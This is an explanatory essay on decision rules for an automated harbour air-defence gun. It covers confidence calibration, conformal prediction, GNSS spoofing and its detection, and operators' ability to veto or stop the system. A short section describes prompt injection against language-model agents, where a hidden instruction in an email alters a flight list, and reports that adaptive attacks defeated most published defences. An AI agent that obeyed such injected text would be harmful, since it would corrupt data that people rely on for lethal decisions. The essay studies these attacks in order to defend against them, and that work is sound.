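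Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, made no real difference. Under moderate cloud, it changed the expected calibration error of the models pretrained on satellite and aerial images from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat. Another type of classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Lehmann and colleagues let the models abstain on the 10% of images where they were least confident. This raised accuracy on the remaining clean images, but the gain shrank to nothing as the corruption got worse, because many of the errors had high confidence scores. This is the most worrying result for a tiered rule, since at the harbour such errors would land in the "engage" tier and the system would not consult the operator. A model's calibration on clean images also barely predicted its rank under cloud, so a navy couldn't use summer trials to pick the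 best system for winter.

The corruptions were artificial, and the team didn't retrain the underlying models, so a system built for bad weather might do better. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports a training method with lower calibration error than most alternatives at every level of distortion on two standard image sets. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested language models on questions in languages that weren't in the calibration data, and got an ECE of 0.08, against 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities. An average calibration error of 8 percentage points is still far too large for a threshold that allows one mistake in 500.

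Lehmann and colleagues suggest using signals other than the model's own confidence, such as how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images. The harbour system could hold fire when that distance is too large, even if the confidence score is 0.999. Whether such signals lead to better-calibrated predictions is still an open question.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed over decades, gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true answer with a probability the user chooses, say 90%, even if the scores are not calibrated.

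It works like this at the harbour:

1. The navy collects 99 objects whose true identity it knows, and which the classifier hasn't seen in training.
2. For each object, it takes the score that the classifier gave to the true category and subtracts it from 1. A large result means the classifier did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and picks the 90th, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose this is 0.7.
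4. For a new object, the system keeps every category with a score of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.
5. If only one category remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

If an object scores 0.62 for "drone", 0.35 for "gull" and 0.03 for "aircraft", the set is {drone, gull}, so the operator gets a question. With a score of 0.90 for "drone", the set would be {drone}.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new object is the same sort of object as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Whenever it is, the true category is in the set. The guarantee holds even with a poor classifier, but the sets are larger, which leads to more questions. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same argument to decide when to alert a test crew, with a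 miss rate that the user chooses.

However, the guarantee holds only on average. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that a guarantee for each kind of input is impossible in general. If light aircraft make up 5% of the traffic, the system could leave "aircraft" out of the set every time one appeared and still meet its 90% target.

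It also depends on new cases resembling the calibration data. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that any ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. A change of season breaks this condition, and so does an enemy who chooses inputs to deceive the sensors.

Uncertainty estimates can become badly unreliable when a model is used on a different patient population. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested this with models that predict kidney disease. The models' sets of possible answers should have contained the correct one 90% of the time, but did so only 22% to 25% of the time. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of patients, and it was wrong for about three quarters of them. A system that acted whenever these two models gave a single answer would almost never have referred a case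 for human review.

It is hard to predict how much coverage will drop when conditions change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight had a 90% coverage target and went through the same disruption, but coverage fell by anywhere from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. Standard statistical tests detected a change in all eight but did not identify which tasks would fail. Lee found that models relying heavily on a single input tended to lose the most coverage, although one such model lost very little. The pattern was much weaker in neural networks, which a camera system would probably use.

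A fall in coverage can at least signal that conditions have changed, but someone has to learn the true answers to notice it. The harbour crew can confirm a gull within seconds, but they may never identify a drone that turned away.

### Robots that ask for help

The best-known test of conformal prediction as a rule for action is KnowNo, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had a language model propose four possible next steps, add a fifth option for "not listed here", and score all five. They used 400 example scenarios to calibrate the cut-off score. If only one option passed, the robot carried it out, and if several did, it asked a person to choose. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which one if there is a plastic bowl and a metal one.

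In one experiment, a robot arm that could ask for help sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. Over 50 trials, it chose the right plan 76% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time, compared with 38% completion when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. With a simpler rule, the robot chose the right plan equally often but asked for help in every trial.

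In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with a target of 85% correct choices chose correctly in 87% of cases and asked a person for help in 67%. It completed only 76% of the tasks, because a robot can choose correctly and still fail to carry out the action, for example by dropping a bowl. The guarantee covered only the choice, and it assumed that the text given to the model described the scene correctly and that the person answered correctly. When the team switched to a weaker language model, the robot still chose correctly in 87% of cases but asked for help in 86%.

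A gun often can't wait for an answer the way a robot can. If the harbour system asked about 92% of its 200 daily objects, the operator would get a question every eight minutes, which is tiring but possible. At the same rate, an attack by ten drones would produce about nine questions in 50 seconds.

Later work tries to reduce the number of questions and make them more useful. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets, so that the robot asks less often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) distinguishes unclear instructions from tasks the robot can't do. Its system samples ten possible actions, predicts and describes their outcomes, and adds the option "none of the above". The robot acts if only one outcome passes the cut-off, asks a question if several do, and asks a person to take the controls if only "none of the above" passes.

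On a cup-moving task, people had to intervene for 6% of the robot's steps. The rate was 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement among several control networks triggered the request. On a harder block-insertion task, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step, which favours a system that asks questions. Each task had 40 test scenarios, so one scenario changes the measured coverage by 2.5 percentage points.

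The harbour system could use the same distinction. If it can't tell whether an object is a drone or a gull, an operator with a good camera can. If the object fits no known category, a list of options would only encourage the operator to guess, so the system should hold fire and show the raw picture.

### Who sets the number

Engineers can measure how often a score of 0.998 is correct, but they have no special authority over the ratio of *W* to *M*, which is a judgement about lives. It makes sense for commanders, with legal advice, to set the ratio and for engineers to use trial data to convert it into a threshold score. If nobody sets the ratio, the supplier's default will apply. The threshold should be in the use statement, and lowering it should require new authorisation.

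In wartime, most of the pressure will probably be to lower the confidence threshold for firing. Everybody on the base sees the damage when a drone gets through, but if the gun holds fire on a student pilot, nothing happens, and the crew may never learn how close it came to shooting. This prediction is based on incentives, and testing it would require records of real threshold changes.

A commander could also loosen the rule without changing the threshold. Changing the assumed share of hostile objects from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 raises the calculated probability that the same alarm is for a hostile object from 9% to 92%. Letting the gun fire if the operator hasn't answered within five seconds would also loosen the rule. The authorisation therefore has to cover these settings too.

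Some reductions would be justified, because *M* can rise. For example, a missed drone could do far more damage when an ammunition ship is at the quay. But if *M* rose to equal *W*, the formula would allow the gun to fire at an object only slightly more likely to be a drone than a light aircraft. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, instead requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object normally used by civilians isn't serving a military purpose. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) locates these rules in Articles 50(1) and 52(3).

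The Pentagon's manual on the law of war rejected such a presumption in 2015, but since 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Another Lieber Institute commentary criticises the manual for not saying how much information is enough. The Department of Defense stresses that commanders may rely on good-faith assessments of the information they have at the time. An engineer can't derive 0.99 or any other figure from this guidance, so a navy would have to set its own minimum for the threshold, which would apply however large *M* becomes.

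### What one number can't express

Schmitt and Schauss (2019) object to treating legal certainty in targeting as a single threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough". The harbour gun illustrates several difficulties with this approach.

A confidence score doesn't show what the object would be if it weren't a drone. Suppose two objects each have a 0.95 probability of being a hostile drone, but if they aren't, the first is a gull and the second is a light aircraft. Firing at the first is reasonable because shooting a gull wastes little more than ammunition, while a 5% chance of killing a pilot is far too high. The formula can handle this if the system reports a probability for every category and the navy sets a separate penalty for firing at each.

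Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, is harder, because firing can harm civilians even when the target is certainly hostile, as when debris from a drone falls on the ferry. Let *C* be the expected harm of this kind if the gun fires. Firing is worthwhile only when (1 − *p*)*W* + *C* < *pM*, so the threshold becomes (*W* + *C*)/(*W* + *M*). With *W* = 99*M* and *C* = 0.5*M*, it rises from 0.99 to 0.995. If *C* is as large as *M*, the threshold reaches 1 and no level of confidence justifies firing.

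The extended formula is an improvement, but it needs a value for *C*, and it isn't the legal test. Reasonable commanders disagree about how many injured passengers would be excessive for destroying one drone. Commanders also may not trade every duty against a benefit. For example, deliberately firing at a ferry full of civilians is unlawful however much it would help the base.

This is why the "hold" tier comes first in the table. People can judge proportionality in advance for a narrow set of situations, such as small drones over open water with no boat in the line of fire, and use the threshold only for the remaining doubt about identity.

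## How can a system tell that it is being deceived?

The tiered rule for the harbour gun works only if the radar, cameras and identification receiver supply true data, and an enemy will try to make them supply false data. Which checks can catch a deception depends mainly on where it enters the system.

### Where deception enters

| Point of entry | What could happen at the harbour | Checks that can help |
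|---|---|---|
| Navigation signals | The ferry's satellite receiver computes a false position, which the ferry then broadcasts | Signed signals, comparison with radar |
| Decoys and camouflage | A drone has the shape and colouring of a gull | Other sensors, the way the object moves |
| Altered images | A pattern on a drone's wing makes the classifier score it as a boat | Several views, a sensor that doesn't use images |
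| Training data | Somebody labels drones as gulls before the engineers train the classifier | Records of where the data came from, tests on separately collected data |
| Text | An email to a software agent that lists expected flights contains a hidden instruction | Keeping instructions apart from data |

Checks during use cannot catch some of these. If the training data were corrupt, the classifier can get even a genuine picture from the camera wrong, so engineers have to check the data before training. Input checks also cannot stop an enemy from sending twelve cheap drones to use up the gun's cap of twelve engagements, because the drones are real and the sensor readings are correct.

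The best public evidence concerns satellite navigation, because ships and aircraft now encounter false signals every day. Jamming drowns out the genuine signals, so the receiver usually loses its position. Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver still reports a position even though it is wrong.

### Authenticating signals and commands

Authentication checks who sent a message. The sender adds a code that outsiders can't forge, and the receiver verifies it. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has authenticated its civil navigation messages this way since July 2025, through a service called OSNMA. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that since December 2025 all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have a tachograph (a device that records driving time) that can use OSNMA.

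OSNMA's authentication code covers the contents of the message, such as the satellite's orbit, but not the signal's travel time, which a receiver uses to work out its own position. A delayed copy of a genuine signal would therefore still carry a valid code. The European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges that OSNMA doesn't prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. The Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes a second service that will authenticate the ranging signal, but that service wasn't yet operating in July 2026.

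Bhatti and Humphreys write in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that military GPS signals resist spoofing because they are unpredictable by design. Civil GPS signals are unencrypted, and their specifications are public. Much civil equipment can't use a better signal. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), Todd Humphreys says that no aircraft flying today has a built-in GPS receiver that can use anything but the original civil signal. Many ships have the same limitation.

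Armed forces use encrypted identification to recognise their own aircraft. A ground station sends a coded challenge, and only a transponder with the right key can compute the right reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed and civil aircraft don't carry the military key. A gun that treated every aircraft that didn't reply as hostile would fire at civil aircraft. Civil identification signals are not authenticated, so a drone can easily broadcast one that identifies it as a light aircraft.

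Commands need authentication as much as sensor data do. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that text messages between pilots and controllers are vulnerable to interception and spoofing. An attacker could, for example, send a false message cancelling a flight's clearance.

However, authentication doesn't establish that a message is true. If the ferry calculates its position from a false satellite signal, it will broadcast the wrong position, even if the broadcast carries a valid code.

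### Comparing independent sensors

The harbour radar can locate the ferry without using the ferry's receiver. If the ferry's broadcast puts it at the pier and the radar finds it in the channel, at least one of them is wrong. An attacker would have to deceive both at once and make the two errors match to avoid detection by this comparison.

Ships often carry a spare GPS receiver, but Bhatti and Humphreys point out that it isn't an independent source, because a false signal affects both receivers equally. False positions can also spread between ships. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes vessels that rebroadcast their own false positions, which then appeared on other ships' charts. If a navigator trusts a position because it fits those of three nearby ships, all four positions might come from the same false signal.

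Old equipment can be useful because it fails differently from newer equipment. Ireland has kept ground-based radio beacons near the end of their service life because they are less vulnerable to interference, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland retains out-of-date air navigation systems in response to Russian jamming* (2026).

Software that combines sensors can also make their readings depend on one another. IFALPA's *GNSS radio frequency interference and signal manipulation*, a bulletin from the international pilots' federation, warns that false satellite data can override more robust sensors. If the ferry's software keeps correcting its compass-based estimate to match the satellite fix, the two will soon agree even if the fix is false, so the software has to compare them before it makes the correction.

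### Physical plausibility and anomalies

A system can also detect deception from a single source if that source reports something impossible. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, looks for pairs of aircraft positions that would require a physically impossible speed, and treats them as a possible sign of spoofing. During the war in Iran in 2026, Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reported ships whose positions appeared on airports, far inland and over a nuclear power plant. A check that flags ship positions on land would catch all of these.

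A careful attacker will keep the false data within the laws of physics. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) analyses this for sensors that count people in streets, where everyone who enters a junction must either leave it or still be there. This conservation law exposes some false counts that would otherwise pass. But each additional sensor an attacker controls creates new ways to cheat, and the law removes only a limited number of them.

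A plausibility check at the harbour could expose the drone that broadcasts a light aircraft's signal. The signal might match the drone's speed, height and position, but if the camera measures a two-metre wingspan, the object isn't a light aircraft.

Plausibility rules catch only the inputs that somebody thought to forbid. Anomaly detection flags data that departs from a model of normal data, so it can catch a trick that nobody foresaw. It also flags harmless but unusual sights, such as an airship or a regatta. When deception is rare, most of its alarms will be false, for the same reason that most drone alarms are false.

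### One check with numbers

A navigation filter is a program that predicts a vehicle's position from its last position, speed and heading, then corrects the prediction with each new satellite fix. Before correcting it, the filter can test whether the fix is believable.

Suppose the ferry's filter predicts a position, and the next fix is 30 m further east and 30 m further north. Normally the difference on each axis has a standard deviation of 10 m, which includes errors in both the prediction and the fix. The filter divides each difference by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up:

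*q* = (30/10)² + (30/10)² = 9 + 9 = 18

If the errors on the two axes are independent and follow a bell curve, *q* has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. The chance that a genuine fix exceeds a limit *L* is then e^(−*L*/2). Setting this chance to 1% gives *L* = −2 ln 0.01 ≈ 9.21. The filter rejects the fix because 18 is above 9.21. A genuine fix would give a *q* of 18 or more about once in 8,100 times.

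A rejection doesn't prove an attack. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019), which applies this test to a drone, interprets a rejection as significant evidence of an error that can be due to an attack. A satellite signal that bounces off a ship's hull might produce the same 30 m. A pass means only that there isn't enough evidence of an attack.

If the ferry gets a fix every second, a 1% false-alarm rate means the filter will reject a genuine one about every 100 seconds, or 864 times a day. That hardly matters if the filter just skips the fix and waits for the next one, but it would be intolerable if each rejection stopped the ferry or locked the gun. To get only one false alarm a month, the engineers would have to raise the limit to about 29.5, and then the fix that was 30 m out on both axes would pass.

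Better filters can slightly ease the trade-off between false alarms and damage from undetected attacks. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) simulated 1,000 random systems and found that, with its filter design, engineers could often set the alarm limit 25% below the level that avoids all false alarms without causing many false alarms. The damage an undetected attacker can do falls in proportion to the limit.

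The system could also match its response to the strength of the evidence. The filter could skip any fix above 9.21 but alert the crew only after three rejections in a row. If errors were independent, chance alone would trigger an alert about once in 12 days. Reflected signals often last for several seconds, so the real rate would be higher.

### Why gradual deception is harder to catch

The test compares each fix with a prediction that depends on earlier fixes. If the first false fix is only slightly wrong, the filter accepts it and shifts its estimate towards it, so the next prediction starts from the wrong position.

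Suppose the filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each accepted fix, and the false position drifts sideways at half a metre a second. The gap between fix and prediction grows to 2.5 m, where a fifth of it equals half a metre, and stays there. This adds only (2.5/10)² ≈ 0.06 to the squared error, which averages 2 even when nothing is wrong. After ten minutes the reported position is 300 m out, so the gun's software would be withholding fire from the wrong area, an empty stretch of water.

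Adding up evidence over time makes such a drift easier to see. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), a study of water networks, describes the chi-square test as suited to sudden anomalies and cumulative tests as better for subtle, long-lasting ones. If the ferry's filter averages 150 differences, the random part shrinks from 10 m to about 0.8 m, and the steady 2.5 m gap just exceeds the 99% limit. But collecting them takes two and a half minutes, and by then the position is 75 m off.

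Real detection methods have also been slow. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022), which proposes a more sensitive test, cites an earlier test that took 15 seconds to detect a fairly obvious drift of five metres per second. Another, for ground vehicles, took three minutes.

More averaging would catch slower drifts, but a steady gap can also have a harmless cause, which at sea is usually an ocean current.

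### The yacht test of 2013

In June 2013, a University of Texas team invited aboard the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, used false GPS signals to lead it off course. Bhatti and Humphreys made the yacht's apparent position drift sideways at half a metre a second, as if a current were pushing it. Once the yacht was 200 m off its line, they increased the drift to two metres a second. Each time the crew corrected the apparent error, they steered the yacht further off course. UT Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* reports that the navigation equipment raised no alarm. The people on board could feel the yacht turn, but the electronic chart showed a straight line.

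The team later ran the recorded data through a detector that used the same squared error as the ferry's filter. The detector ran its test every 250 seconds, a compromise between testing so often that no single difference looks surprising and testing so rarely that an attacker may be able to finish between tests. Bhatti and Humphreys tried five starting times for the tests. The detector never caught the slow drift before the yacht was 200 m off its line, but with four of the five starting times it caught the faster drift before the yacht was 700 m off.

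The result somewhat understates the detector's ability. The slow attack was designed as a worst case, and the yacht's speed log wasn't working, so the detector had to assume a constant 15 knots. Still, Bhatti and Humphreys doubted that any detector using a ship's ordinary navigation sensors could catch such a subtle attack in time. They recommended adding a receiver that examines the signals themselves, preferably with two antennas. Two antennas can distinguish genuine signals, which arrive from satellites all over the sky, from false ones, which usually come from a single transmitter.

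A wider safety margin also helps. In their model, the risk of an undetected attack fell to nearly zero if a ship could safely stray seven kilometres from its route, which a ferry in a harbour channel cannot do.

### Interference in 2025 and 2026

When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote up the yacht test, they knew of no confirmed malicious attack of this kind. Interference has since become routine. *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (RNT Foundation, 2026), a summary of an Aviation Week article, reports that EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in aviation in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to landing. It also cites a belief that the true number is 50 times higher. EASA's list for the week to 25 November 2026 names 43 regions of airspace, including Ankara, Warsaw and Delhi, as the main ones affected by jamming or spoofing.

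The war in Iran caused a sudden increase in satellite navigation interference at sea. Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* counted 1,735 episodes affecting 655 cargo ships in the first days after 28 February 2026, each typically lasting three to four hours. Many of the ships may not have been targets. Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation thought neighbouring countries were most likely trying to stop Iranian strikes. A navy that interferes with satellite signals to confuse drones could also corrupt its own ferry data.

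Defences in ordinary receivers have improved slowly. About a decade ago, Psiaki and Humphreys reported in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection* that off-the-shelf receivers had no defences against spoofing. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (Argo, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) still found little evidence that smartphones can detect or resist it. The paper also describes how an easy test can mislead. In one study, three phones mostly ignored the false position, but when the same researchers tested 18 phones under harder conditions, many more reported it as true.

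### Instructions hidden in text

Defences for language models have also looked strong because the tests were easy. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) adapted their attacks to each defence and defeated most of the published defences they tried, including many that had seemed almost perfect in their original evaluations.

Software agents that use these models are hard to protect because instructions and data both reach the model as text. For example, an agent at the harbour might read emails from the flying club and keep a list of expected flights. The model may mistake a sentence in one of those emails for an order from the navy.

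*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that the defences that last tend to use properties an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as where a text came from. The harbour software can label an email as coming from outside the base and keep that label whatever the email contains. It can then block outside text from changing any setting.

Putting the check outside the model also helps. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for keeping a model from revealing secrets. All those that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in separate application code, which checked each response before delivery, let no secrets through. However, a filter can recognise a secret more easily than a false entry in a flight list, which looks like any other entry. It would be safer to let the agent only draft the list and have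 the duty officer check it against the airfield's own records before approving it.

### What to do after a failed check

The right response depends on how much the check reveals. Argo and colleagues distinguish between detecting that some signals are false, identifying which ones, and restoring a position using only the genuine ones. A receiver that can only detect spoofing has to stop using satellite navigation, while one that can also identify the false signals may be able to continue without them.

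A system can safely stop using an input only if it has something else to use. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) describes a Finnair flight that had to climb again when interference disrupted its approach to Kuopio, Finland. It landed on time from a different direction. *Safe Management of Vessel Transit through the Strait of Hormuz* (BIMCO, 2026), a shipping industry guide, advises crews to plan for having no reliable satellite signal during the entire passage. It also advises them to choose landmarks in advance for fixing their position by radar, and to practise losing the signal at least once before they set out.

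The crew also has to know that the system has switched to a fallback. In 1995 the GPS antenna cable on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* came loose, and the unit began estimating the ship's position from compass and speed alone. Nobody on the bridge noticed, and according to Bhatti and Humphreys, the error had grown to 31 km by the time the ship ran aground near Nantucket. An ordinary fault caused the accident, but a crew could also fail to notice a fallback triggered by spoofing.

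For the harbour gun, the response could vary with the conflict:

- If the ferry's broadcast and the radar disagree, the gun treats both positions as occupied.
- If the camera and an identification signal disagree, the gun holds fire on that object and puts it at the top of the operator's list.
- If the radar contradicts itself, the gun stops firing automatically, since it has no other way to aim at long range.

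The system should start relying on a source again only after that source has agreed with the others for some time. Otherwise an attacker could get the source accepted again by pausing the deception for a few seconds.

### When the fallback becomes the target

An enemy who knows how a system responds to a failed check can trigger that response. BIMCO reports that attackers have placed fake ship echoes near a vessel's path to make the vessel change course or speed. BIMCO tells crews to prioritize what they see by eye and on radar.

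Aviation has a similar problem with warnings, even when nobody intends to cause it. Hunt reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that false satellite signals have set off "pull up" alarms in aircraft flying at a safe height. EASA wants airlines to report the steep, uncoordinated climbs that can follow. Climbing is the right response to a real mountain, but an unexpected climb can take an aircraft into the path of another. Crews who learn to ignore false alarms may also ignore a real one.

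The harbour gun's fallback is to hold fire, which is what an attacker wants. If any disagreement between sensors locked the whole gun, an attacker could disable it with a cheap transmitter just before the drones arrived. The use statement already creates a similar weakness by barring the gun from firing automatically at anything that broadcasts an aircraft's identification signal.

The navy can limit the damage by keeping each fallback narrow. If the ferry's position is doubtful, the system should block shots only across the places where the ferry might be. Locking the whole gun should require stronger evidence, such as a fault that two independent sensors confirm. The base also needs a second defence that doesn't depend on the same inputs.

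Letting the gun fire when its checks fail would be a mistake. Interference makes an attack somewhat more likely, but it may also come from a friendly jammer or a war several hundred kilometres away. If the software treated interference as proof of an attack, an enemy could send false signals to make the gun shoot at a student pilot. The remaining doubtful cases have to go to the operator, and an attacker can easily create them.

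## Can a person really stop the system in time?

The harbour gun passes any case it can't settle to the operator, who can also stop a shot that the gun is about to fire on its own. The operator may have only seconds to decide the case or stop the shot, and people are bad at catching the rare mistakes of a machine that is usually right.

### Five forms of control

| Form | What the person does | At the harbour |
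|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Agrees before the system acts | Selects a doubtful object as a target |
| Veto | Forbids an action before it starts | Cancels a shot while the gun is aiming |
| Abort | Ends an action that has started | Cuts a burst short |
| Takeover | Does the task in place of the system | Aims the gun by hand |
| Shutdown | Switches the system off | Cuts power to the gun |

Prior approval puts the operator in the loop, while a veto puts the operator on the loop.

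Every form of control requires information, time, a working link, authority and a physical means of intervening, but in different amounts. To veto a shot sensibly, the operator has to know something about what the gun is aiming at, because cancelling the wrong shot lets a drone through. Shutdown takes less knowledge, since an operator who sees the gun tracking gulls can cut the power without understanding the fault, but it leaves the base without a gun. Takeover requires the most of the operator, who has to find the drone, aim and fire, perhaps after months without practice.

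An operator may have a working stop button but lack the authority to use it. If the operator must telephone the duty officer before stopping the gun, the call will use up the time available to intervene. An operator who expects a reprimand for every unnecessary stop will also hesitate.

A stop button that sends a request to the targeting software works only if that software is running, so a switch that cuts the firing circuit directly is safer. Neither can stop bullets already fired. An operator could abort a guided interceptor after launch, but only if it carried a radio receiver and could turn away or destroy itself on command.

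### A time budget for the operator

The drones considered so far flew at 40 metres a second. Suppose a jet-powered drone approaches at 300 metres a second, and the radar detects it at three kilometres because it is larger. It will reach the quay in ten seconds, but the operator will have less time than that to act. The delays below are illustrative, and a navy would have to measure its own.

| | Fast drone | Slow drone |
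|---|---|---|
| Speed and detection distance | 300 m/s at 3 km | 40 m/s at 2 km |
| Flight time to the quay | 10 s | 50 s |
| Software classifies the object and displays it | −2 s | −2 s |
| Signals travel to the operator and back | −0.5 s | −0.5 s |
| Gun turns, aims, fires and hits | −3 s | −3 s |
| Drone covers the last 300 m, where a hit is too late | −1 s | −7.5 s |
| **Left for the operator** | **3.5 s** | **37 s** |

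In general, if *D* is the detection distance, *d* the distance at which a hit comes too late, *v* the drone's speed and *f* the fixed delays (5.5 seconds here), the operator has

*t* = (*D* − *d*)/*v* − *f*

The time a person needs depends on the task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave volunteers 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. If a trained operator also needs 7 seconds, the formula gives a maximum speed of 2,700/12.5 = 216 metres a second for a drone detected at three kilometres. Ten slow drones arriving together rush the operator about as much as one fast drone does, because they leave 3.7 seconds for each.

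The navy can give the operator more time to decide. A radar that detected the fast drone 1,050 metres further out would increase that time to seven seconds. Letting the gun turn and aim while the operator is deciding might save another two. But these gains disappear if several fast drones come at once.

A veto is nominal when removing the operator would change almost nothing. In 3.5 seconds, an operator might react to something glaring, such as a ferry in the middle of the camera image, but couldn't check an identification. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without specifying a number of seconds.

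Requiring approval for fast drones wouldn't restore the operator's judgement, because an operator who ran out of time would simply let the drone hit the base. The navy therefore has to make some decisions before it activates the gun:

- whether the gun may fire at objects above a certain speed unless the operator objects
- which friendly aircraft will fly nearby, and by what route
- whether the ferry will sail during the alert
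- how many fast objects the gun may engage before it stops and waits.

The officer then makes the real decision about force when activating the gun, and needs the flight plans and the ferry timetable at that point.

Fast objects are a narrower problem because gulls, boats and light aircraft don't travel at 300 metres a second, although the navy's own jets can. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* considers full automation often best for rigid tasks with a low probability of failure. Firing at very fast objects in closed airspace comes close to that description. Sorting 200 slow objects a day is not that kind of task, and the operator usually has time to think.

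### When the link is lost

The harbour operator is connected to the gun by cable. Suppose the navy also flies an armed patrol drone by radio. An operator selects a hostile uncrewed boat as the drone's target, and then the link fails. The drone's designers have to decide in advance what it does when this happens.

A drone that loses its link to its operator could hold fire. This protects bystanders best, because no one can abort a shot while the link is down. However, an enemy could then disarm the drone with a jammer, which is one reason for building drones that don't need a link, as in Ukraine.

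The drone could return to base. The link may recover on the way, and the navy keeps the drone. But the jamming that cut the link may also have corrupted the drone's navigation, and the flight home takes a loaded weapon over the harbour.

The drone could continue its attack on the boat, since a person has already selected it. Jamming would then gain the enemy little, and the drone would act much as a missile does after launch. But the operator's knowledge goes out of date, and within a minute the ferry could be beside the boat. The drone might also lose sight of the boat and pick up a similar one, which would amount to selecting a new target.

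A combination seems best. The drone could hold fire as soon as the link drops and head home after a minute. The navy could allow it to continue an attack only if it has kept the selected boat in view throughout and the last contact was less than, say, 20 seconds ago. If the drone is allowed to choose new targets after losing the link, it becomes an unsupervised autonomous weapon system, and the navy should authorise it as one before launch.

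Returning has one more danger. An aircraft flying home approaches its own side's air defences, and these may mistake it for an attack.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence missile system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars.

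The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that the batteries did their main job well. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But the US Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which is consistent with two of eleven engagements.

The Defense Science Board identified several causes. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Communication with other air-defence systems was so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but over Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. The batteries may have observed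 friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error rate could produce a shootdown.

The Board wanted more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft. The corridors seem more dependable because they don't rely on anyone spotting an error in seconds. An operator who sees a false classification, gets no identification reply and can't reach headquarters might well approve the shot.

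A navy could require approval on quiet days and switch to a veto during an attack, but neither setting suits missiles and aircraft arriving at the same time, which the Board expected future Patriot crews to face. Separate rules for each kind of target would work better, such as a veto for anything on a ballistic path and approval for anything that flies like an aeroplane. However, these rules depend on the software classifying targets correctly, and in the Patriot errors it had put an aircraft in the ballistic category.

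### How people treat a machine that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

In a 1999 paper, *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often people missed events that a computer aid failed to announce and how often they followed its false instructions. Eighty students performed tasks on a basic flight simulator, such as watching gauges and pressing a button when one entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that told them when to respond. The experimenters told these students that the gauges were always right but the aid was not. Aviation Today (2000) reported that students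 with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a false instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time.

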